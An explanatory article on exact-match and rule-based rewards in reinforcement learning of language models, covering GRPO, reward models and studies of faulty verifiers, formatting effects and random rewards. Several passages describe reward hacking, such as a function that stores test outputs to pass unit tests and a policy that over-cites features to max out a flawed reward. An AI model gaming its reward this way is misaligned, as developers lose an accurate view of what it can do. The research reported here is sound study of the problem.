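# Exact-match rewards in reinforcement learning of language models, and their limits for learning human preferences

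## What is a rule-based reward, and how does a model learn from it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring its outputs. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. By then, a model has learned to continue text from a very large body of documents, and usually also to imitate example answers.

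For general conversation, the reward usually comes indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. For mathematics and programming, a fixed program with no learned component can often score the responses instead, and its score is called a rule-based reward. The most common rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the final answer in the response equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

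Researchers who compare training methods have relied heavily on exact-match rewards because they remove the errors of a learned reward model from the experiment. But most of the things people want from a chatbot have no reference answer to match, so it matters in practice whether findings made with exact match also hold for rewards learned from human preferences.

### The policy and its updates

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human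 Feedback*). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy and written π(y|x).

Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield a correct response on one try and a wrong one on the next, and training relies on this variation. The algorithm samples some responses, scores them, and compares each score with a baseline, which is roughly the expected score. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A response with zero advantage causes no change. The model is never shown a correct solution, so it must produce one by chance before training can reinforce it.

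### Checking an answer by exact match

Lambert gives a small example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same textbook. The problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The training set pairs the prompt with the reference answer, 77, which the policy never receives. A sampled response lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and ends with \boxed{77}, a LaTeX command for typesetting 77 in a box. The program extracts the boxed answer with a regular expression (a search pattern for text), compares it with the reference and returns a reward of 1 because they match.

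Another response that counts 1 as a prime and puts 78 in the box would earn 0. A third might add the numbers wrongly, make a second mistake that cancels the first, and put 77 in the box. It would earn 1, because the check covers only the contents of the box.

Between extraction and comparison comes normalisation, which is where the word "exact" begins to need care. A reference of 1/2 and an answer of 0.5 are the same number but different strings. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, works in three steps, according to its documentation on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software:

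1. It searches the response with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the last match has priority.
2. It converts the extracted text into an expression in SymPy, a computer algebra system.
3. It compares that expression with the reference.

Not every setup does this much. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, describes a reward parser for MATH, a dataset of competition problems. With Math-Verify installed, the parser tests whether two answers are mathematically equivalent. Without it, the parser strips white space and compares the strings. The same response, 0.5 against a reference of 1/2, can thus earn 1 on one machine and 0 on another, depending on an optional package. (How often checkers go wrong, and what the mistakes do to training, is a subject of its own.)

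A verifier is anything that checks whether a response is correct, and exact match is one kind. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the model's code on known inputs. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some setups give partial credit. Infinitely many different programs would pass, so this task has no single reference text, unlike the sum of primes. Other verifiers check whether a response follows instructions, such as a minimum word count.

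Developers often add rewards for things other than correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) added a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags and weighted it equally with the accuracy reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) applied a 10-point penalty to any response that reached the length limit before ending properly. These rewards are also rule-based, and a policy can improve on them without solving more problems.

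### From scores to advantages

A reward of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, gets its baseline from a second neural network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy and costs a good deal of memory. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed doing without it. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

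Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take a group of eight responses to one problem, of which three are correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Across the group they sum to zero. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight in computing the standard deviation gets +1.21 and −0.72.)

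With 0-or-1 rewards the only thing that varies is how many of the eight are right:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one.

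In the top and bottom rows, every response has the same score, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, the chance that all eight samples are correct is 0.9^8, or 43%. At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all eight are right or all eight are wrong is under 1%. Problems of medium difficulty therefore provide most of the signal. With a format reward, eight wrong answers can still receive different scores if only some have the required tags, and the policy then learns to use the tags.

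Every token in a response receives the same advantage. In a correct solution to the primes problem, an unnecessary detour gets the same +1.29 as the step that determined the answer. The model begins to favor useful steps over detours only after many samples, because useful steps appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

GRPO also keeps PPO's method of limiting the size of each update. It tracks the ratio of the new probability of the sampled text to the old one. With a common limit of 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 no longer improves the objective for a response with positive advantage, and lowering it below 0.8 no longer improves it for one with negative advantage. The number of responses sampled per question varies widely between projects. Shao and colleagues sampled 64, while DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 32 questions in each training step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero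 was trained without the usual imitation of example answers.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

The advantage formula works equally well with scores of 0 and 1 and with the kind of scores a reward model produces, such as 0.3, 1.1 and −2.4.

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologizing politely and giving a new date. The other suggests saying they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. An annotator prefers the polite one. A program has no reference answer to match here, and writing a perfect reply would be harder for the annotator than picking the better of two.

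To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the exponential is about 0.61 and the probability is 1/1.61, or 62%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement among annotators. At a gap of 0.5, it predicts that 38 in 100 will choose the response with the lower score. One derivation, given by Zeng and colleagues, adds a random disturbance to each score at the moment of choice and assumes that the person picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result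 is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If the two scores differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.47 when the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 0.97 when they chose the other. In both cases, the next adjustment raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

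Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that under this formula only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. A reward-model score of 1 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses, whereas an exact-match reward of 1 means the answer matched, whatever the problem. This matters less for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to every score.

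### The objective and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, typically from before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probability, averaged over responses using the new probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The second term, called the KL penalty, multiplies the divergence by the coefficient β, so a larger β penalizes the same change more heavily. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*,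 a survey by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), notes that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, also had an optional third term that kept the policy good at predicting ordinary text.

The penalty is needed because the score that training maximises (the proxy reward) can differ from what the designer wants (the true reward). A reward model is a proxy, fitted to a limited set of comparisons between responses that resemble the reference model's. Liu and colleagues warn that without a penalty, the policy may move far from such responses and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without doing what the designer intended, is called reward hacking. A fixed program is also a proxy. For the Fibonacci task, a function that only stores the outputs 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs would pass every test and earn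 full reward.

Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model's score in this objective with a verification function that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They kept the rest of the objective, including the KL penalty, as it was in RLHF.

In the general solution that Zeng and colleagues give for the objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. With an exact-match reward of 1 or 0, every correct response gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every incorrect response gets a factor of 1. If the reference model answers a problem correctly three times in eight and β is 0.5, the factor for correct responses is about 7.4. The odds of a correct answer rise from 0.6 to about 4.4, a success rate of 82%. If one correct response was twice as likely as another before training, it is still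 twice as likely in this solution, however clear or muddled either of them is. A learned reward can give each correct response a different factor, so it favors clear responses to the extent that the reward model's score reflects clarity. Real training runs only approximate this solution.

### Where the method and its names come from

Lambert remarks that training on the correctness of answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Several methods have applied it to language models. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) and TRICE used reference answers to improve written-out reasoning in 2022 and 2023. VinePPO later used a PPO-based algorithm with a binary reward for correct answers on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

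*DeepSeekMath*, from February 2024, introduced GRPO, the algorithm that researchers now associate with exact match, as a way to use a learned reward with less computation. Wu and colleagues list it among systems trained with verifiable rewards, but in the paper's experiments Shao and colleagues ran GRPO with a "Model" reward, which they distinguish from a "Rule" reward that depends on whether the answer is correct. They had trained the reward model on the rule's judgments, so exact match influenced GRPO's training indirectly. They also argued that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which themselves learn from comparisons.

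Lambert and colleagues introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024 with *Tülu 3*, a set of openly documented models. They had first meant to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards", Lambert recalls, but that name fits tasks with one known answer better than it fits code or formatting instructions. They trained with PPO rather than GRPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them from GSM8K and MATH, where exact match was the check. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The setup still drew on learned preferences, because the value model started as a copy of a reward model.

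DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1, and made the approach famous. Lambert counts the two models as its first successful deployments. DeepSeek-AI first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only accuracy and format rewards. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, they were prone to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them takes extra computation. In the later training of DeepSeek-R1, it did use reward models for general conversation, where no rule was available.

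The phrase "rule-based reward" has a second meaning. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which the rules are sentences about how a chatbot should refuse or comply, for example that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not be judgmental. A language model grades each response by estimating the probability that each of several simple statements about it is true. A linear formula, with weights fitted to example rankings, combines these probabilities into a score, which the training procedure adds to the output of an ordinary reward model. People wrote the rules, but the neural network that applies them makes mistakes. The largest grader tested was right about 94% of the time on hand-labelled examples, and the smallest 44%. This method is closer to grading with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a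 judge model checks one by one, than to exact match.

DeepSeek-AI at one point calls its accuracy check the "accuracy reward model", which is confusing because, for mathematics, the check is a program that compares a boxed answer with a reference and has no trained parameters.

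## Why study optimisation with a deterministic reward, and what does it isolate?

When a trained model falls short of what its developers wanted, either the training algorithm or the reward may be to blame. A short identity separates the two. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, meaning its average true reward over prompts and sampled responses, and let Ĵ(π) be its average proxy reward. Let π* be the policy with the highest true value and π̂ the policy that training actually produced. Adding and subtracting the proxy values of both policies splits the shortfall into three parts:

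J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The left bracket is how much the proxy undervalues the best policy. The middle bracket is the optimisation error, which is how far the trained policy scores below the best policy on the proxy. The right bracket is how much the proxy overvalues the trained policy.

Suppose the best policy answers 90% of problems correctly, but the checker rejects some of its correct answers and scores it at 85%. The trained policy answers 70% correctly, but the checker accepts some of its wrong answers and scores it at 80%. The true shortfall of 20 points is made up of 5 points from undervaluing the best policy, 5 from optimisation error and 10 from overvaluing the trained policy. The checker's scores alone show a shortfall of only 5 points.

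Overvaluation tends to grow during training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. A policy that exploits such mistakes thoroughly can score higher on the proxy than the best policy does, which makes the optimisation error negative.

If the reward is exact, Ĵ equals J for every policy, so undervaluation and overvaluation are both zero and the whole shortfall is optimisation error. When a researcher changes the algorithm and the score rises, the rise cannot come from the policy exploiting a flaw in the reward. With learned rewards, researchers can similarly separate optimisation error from reward error only by using another model in place of people's true preferences.

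Whether a reward is exact depends on J. A flawless answer checker is exact if the designer cares only about final answers, but if the designer also wants sound reasoning, it overvalues every response that reaches the right answer through mistakes that cancel out.

Comparisons between algorithms need less than exactness. For policies A and B, trained with different algorithms, the measured difference is

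Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B) = [J(A) − J(B)] + [overvaluation of A − overvaluation of B]

A checker that misjudges policies A and B by the same amount does not change the comparison between them, but one that parses A's answers more reliably than B's distorts it. Optimisation error depends on the algorithm, the starting model, the training problems and the amount of computation, and an exact reward holds none of these constant.

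Deterministic rewards also have considerable practical advantages. A fixed program gives the same response the same score every time, so another laboratory can reproduce the scoring. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that such rewards take little compute and need no human annotation. Small teams can run experiments because there is no reward model to train or keep in memory. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a long series of runs on one or a few graphics processors. The training signal can also be the same as the evaluation metric. A policy can be trained on exact match with one set of problems and tested on exact match with another, whereas a higher reward-model score does not establish that people prefer the responses.

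### Training against rewards with known flaws

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly, then trained models on deliberately damaged versions of that reward.

The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a program that allows or blocks requests, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. The gate reads ten features of the request, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, and checks rules in order until one matches. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to tabulate every decision.

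A program called the oracle uses this table to compute which features determined each decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient.

The true reward scores the features cited in the policy's explanation on precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The reward is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision. If exactly three features settle a decision, citing only those three earns a reward of 1. Adding five irrelevant features lowers precision to 3/8 and the reward to about 0.55.

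Arunkumar and colleagues damaged this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps, using group-relative advantages as in GRPO. The oracle also scored every response, but its scores did not affect training. The model had already learned to imitate example explanations and began with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 cases from gates outside the training set. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

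| Reward used in training | Proxy reward at the end of training | True reward on held-out gates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated gate with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Related features count as the same | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random misreading of 5% of features | 0.814 | 0.821 |
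| Random misreading of 15% of features | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading of 30% of features | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The proxy column is almost useless for predicting the true one. The sufficiency reward ended near its maximum, while the true reward fell below its starting point. The sufficiency reward checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and citing nearly everything is always enough. The average number of citations per explanation rose accordingly, from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. On the held-out gates, the first sufficiency run had a proxy reward of 0.940 and a true reward of 0.667. The overvaluation in the identity, which most studies cannot measure, was therefore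 0.273.

The outdated gate's scores were far too low, but it still ranked good explanations above bad ones most of the time, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on rankings within a group. Policies trained with this gate did about as well as those trained with the exact reward.

The "correct decision only" row is the relevant one for exact match, because that reward also checks the outcome and ignores the reasons. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each damaged reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. For the decision-only reward the rate was 0.504, which is about chance. During training, nearly every response named the right decision, so the scores within a group were identical, the advantages were zero, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. An answer check can therefore judge answers with perfect accuracy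 and still provide no guidance about reasoning.

They also fitted a formula for the damage, defined as the true reward lost relative to training on the exact reward:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the rate at which the reward prefers the worse explanation, and u is the share of steps with any learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for rewards that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. A second implementation, with different software and hardware, reproduced the direction of the effects but not their size. The sufficiency reward did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Several planned tests failed to explain this difference. The coefficients were also much smaller. The formula is best read as a ranking of how dangerous the rewards are on one narrow task with small models.

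A further test shows that a single score can mislead. On real access rules that the models had not seen, the policy that over-cited under the sufficiency reward got the highest F1, 0.779. Those rules favor broad citation, so the policy's over-citation was evident from its low precision but not from its F1.

### Comparing training algorithms on one benchmark

Researchers more often use exact match to keep the scoring rule fixed while they vary the algorithm. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) did this in about 240 training runs, most of them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The experiments took about 235 hours of processor time, which Li prices at roughly $705.

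Li compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using one software framework. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate reference solutions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. IPO, KTO and SimPO are related to DPO, but SimPO uses no reference model. The other three algorithms are versions of GRPO and sample new responses during training. SGRPO, the most successful of the three, limits updates token by token.

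The yardstick was exact-match accuracy on 1,319 test problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

| Algorithm | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
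| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SGRPO leads at 1.5 billion parameters and SimPO comes last among the algorithms shown. At 7 billion, SimPO is first and SFT is last. (The other two versions of GRPO did much worse where Li ran them. One scored 0.15% on the smallest model.)

The gap between algorithms also depended on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, 19.3 points separated the best and worst of five algorithms on GSM8K. When Li tested the same models on the harder MATH problems, the spread was 0.54 points, and SimPO rose from fifth place to second. On three general benchmarks, the spread was 0.47 points. The large GSM8K differences did not transfer to MATH, but the MATH results are weak evidence of which algorithm is better there. With 5,000 problems and accuracies near 27%, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points, though Li interprets the new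 order as an inversion of the ranking.

Li also tried 20 versions of DPO, with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original after a correction for multiple comparisons, although the best scored 4.1 points higher. This doesn't establish that the versions perform equally well, because scores typically varied by around two points between runs, and five runs per version are too few to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points was large enough to be clear.

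The design has other limits, several of which Li acknowledges. All the models belong to one family. SGRPO, which did best at 1.5 billion parameters, needed too much compute to run at 3 and 7 billion, so Li could not compare it at 7 billion with the method that did best there. Li trained the 7-billion models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li found that this made no clear difference at 3 billion, but could not check at 7 billion. The preference pairs were synthetic, so the study contains no human judgments.

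A bug also made supposedly independent runs of most algorithms byte-for-byte identical, because a PyTorch component that shuffles the training data ignored the random seed. Li fixed this and repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some of those at 3 billion. The 7-billion results still amount to about one run per algorithm, and at that size adjacent algorithms in the ranking are only about one to four points apart.

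Using a deterministic reward removed none of these problems. They are all part of the optimisation error, in which the effects of the algorithm are hard to separate from those of the starting model, the data and chance.

### When a better format looks like better mathematics

Even without further training, the 3-billion-parameter model in the table has lower accuracy than a model half its size because of how answers are extracted. It scores 10.69% under the strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, but 62.9% under a flexible rule that looks for the answer elsewhere in the text. So most of the answers that the strict rule marked wrong were correct but not in the expected format.

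The choice between strict and flexible scoring can change whether training appears to help or hurt. According to Li, SFT at 3 billion parameters narrowed the gap between strict and flexible scores from 52.2 points to 26.2. If SFT's strict score of about 18% comes from the same run, its flexible score was about 44%, and SFT gained almost 8 points by the strict rule but lost almost 19 by the flexible one.

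The reversal at 7 billion parameters looks similar. SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its flexible score, while SFT's was 3.9 points below. Strict scoring put SimPO 9.4 points ahead of SFT, but flexible scoring would put it only about 0.6 points ahead. Li accepts that format drives the reversal. Format also drives part of the large jump between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, which Li attributes to scale.

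Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect on models that other groups had released. In one example, a model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before reinforcement learning and puts B in a \boxed{} command afterwards. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the second. On 500 such science questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with this extractor and 9.8 points, on the same outputs, with one that reads answers in either form.

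Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three non-mathematical multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. By this measure, 82% of the reported improvement was a change of format. The figure was 77% when the responses were instead read by language models that knew neither the answer key nor the extractors' readings. It was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer.

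The effect depends on whether the starting model already writes answers the way the checker expects. On free-form mathematics, Lyu found that models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers both before and after training, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. The effect was also nearly absent in a 32-billion-parameter pair whose starting model already boxed its answers when asked.

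In terms of the comparison formula, the extractor undervalued the two policies by different amounts. Researchers can correct for this without new training by keeping the original outputs, scoring every model with the same extractor, and then repeating the scoring with a more permissive one. If the gain shrinks sharply, much of it came from formatting.

### What random rewards can teach

A stranger result comes from rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with a series of worse ones. (A different Shao, Zhihong, led *DeepSeekMath*.) Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

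| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Answer matches the correct reference | 29.1 |
| Answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answer matches a wrong reference | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Response contains a non-empty box | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, every response has an expected advantage of zero. The updates still change the policy, but on average they should not move it towards correct answers. Yet coin-toss rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Someone who had run only the correct-reward experiment could easily have credited all 29.1 points to learning from the answer key.

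Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, generally stayed flat or got worse under rewards of this kind. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training therefore seemed to bring out a useful habit that the model already had. There are three rival explanations for why a random reward would do this.

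In the version of *Spurious Rewards* published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which is GRPO's limit on the size of updates. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the limit takes effect, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The random increases and decreases may then fail to cancel out, and habits that are already common, which for this model included reasoning in code, may become more common.

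Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs the limit affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation doesn't settle the matter, because a small push that always points the same way can matter more over many updates than a large one that averages to zero. Their experiment is stronger evidence, because random rewards still often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping switched off, and performance sometimes declined with it switched on.

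A benchmark may be contaminated, meaning that the model saw its problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate of exact completion was zero.

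Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with long expressions of random numbers and operations. On these problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that random rewards on MATH-500 had only helped the model retrieve what it had memorised. They also found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat template, so part of the apparent gain from training was recovery from an unhelpful prompt format.

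The evidence for memorisation is strong, but the new problems also test a different skill from MATH-500. They require evaluating an expression to many decimal places rather than solving a competition problem, and the habits that random rewards bring out may be less useful for that. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is later than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards. Results for the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

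**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models can tolerate random rewards because most of their responses are correct anyway. A correct checker would give the c correct responses in a group of G a combined advantage of c(G − c)/G, before division by the standard deviation. They show that random rewards destroy this same amount on average. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a model that is usually right loses less. But in each case the loss is the entire useful signal, so the correct responses get no net credit on average. The calculation therefore helps to explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

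Stronger models did improve more in their experiments. A Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the run became unstable and collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not show similar gains. However, Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base and its DeepSeek teacher, so contamination could explain its improvement.

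Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations using two saved versions of one OLMo model. One came from the end of pretraining, the long stage of learning from general text. The other came slightly later, after some training on a curated, more task-focused mixture of text. The test problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorised them.

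In 16 paired runs, both versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When they came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both versions learned from the same responses and rewards, the difference between them must come from something in the model being trained, not from the accuracy of the responses. In another experiment, prompts made of random tokens helped when they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but did almost nothing without it.

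One run improved from 13.5% to 80.0% accuracy, but it was the best of 16, and choosing the best run by test accuracy still uses the correct answers. The instruction also specified where to write the final answer, so some of the gain could again come from formatting. The averages still show that random rewards can help without leaked test questions.

Contamination probably explains much of the original result on MATH-500, and neither clipping nor the accuracy of the responses explains the rest convincingly. The best-supported general claim is that training can bring out habits the starting model already has, and models differ greatly in this respect even when they start with equal scores. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both began at 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

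The direct control for experiments on algorithms is to repeat the training with random rewards on the same starting model and measure how much of the gain remains. Repeating the experiment on a second model family tests whether the result is specific to Qwen. Using problems generated by a program or written after the model's training data ended reduces the risk that the model has memorised the answers.

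### Unequal budgets and forced guesses

Even with a perfect checker, a comparison between two models can be unfair if they are tested under different conditions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this budget mismatch in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper with some experiments. The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with its base model's pass@1 would therefore suggest a large improvement even if training had changed nothing.

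Tu and colleagues re-evaluated published models using the same checker and family of prompts, averaging over 32 single attempts per problem. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), some models scored higher than published and others scored lower.

| Model | Published score | Score under common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
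| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Budgets are only part of the explanation, because prompts, software settings and test set versions also differed. The comparison covers only trained models, so it shows how fragile the published numbers are but not how much of each model's improvement over its base model would remain.

Chance also affects scores. The AIME set has 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points, and Tu and colleagues estimate that seeds and sampling settings can shift results by 3 to 5 points either way. Verma describes an evaluation in which the models' ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

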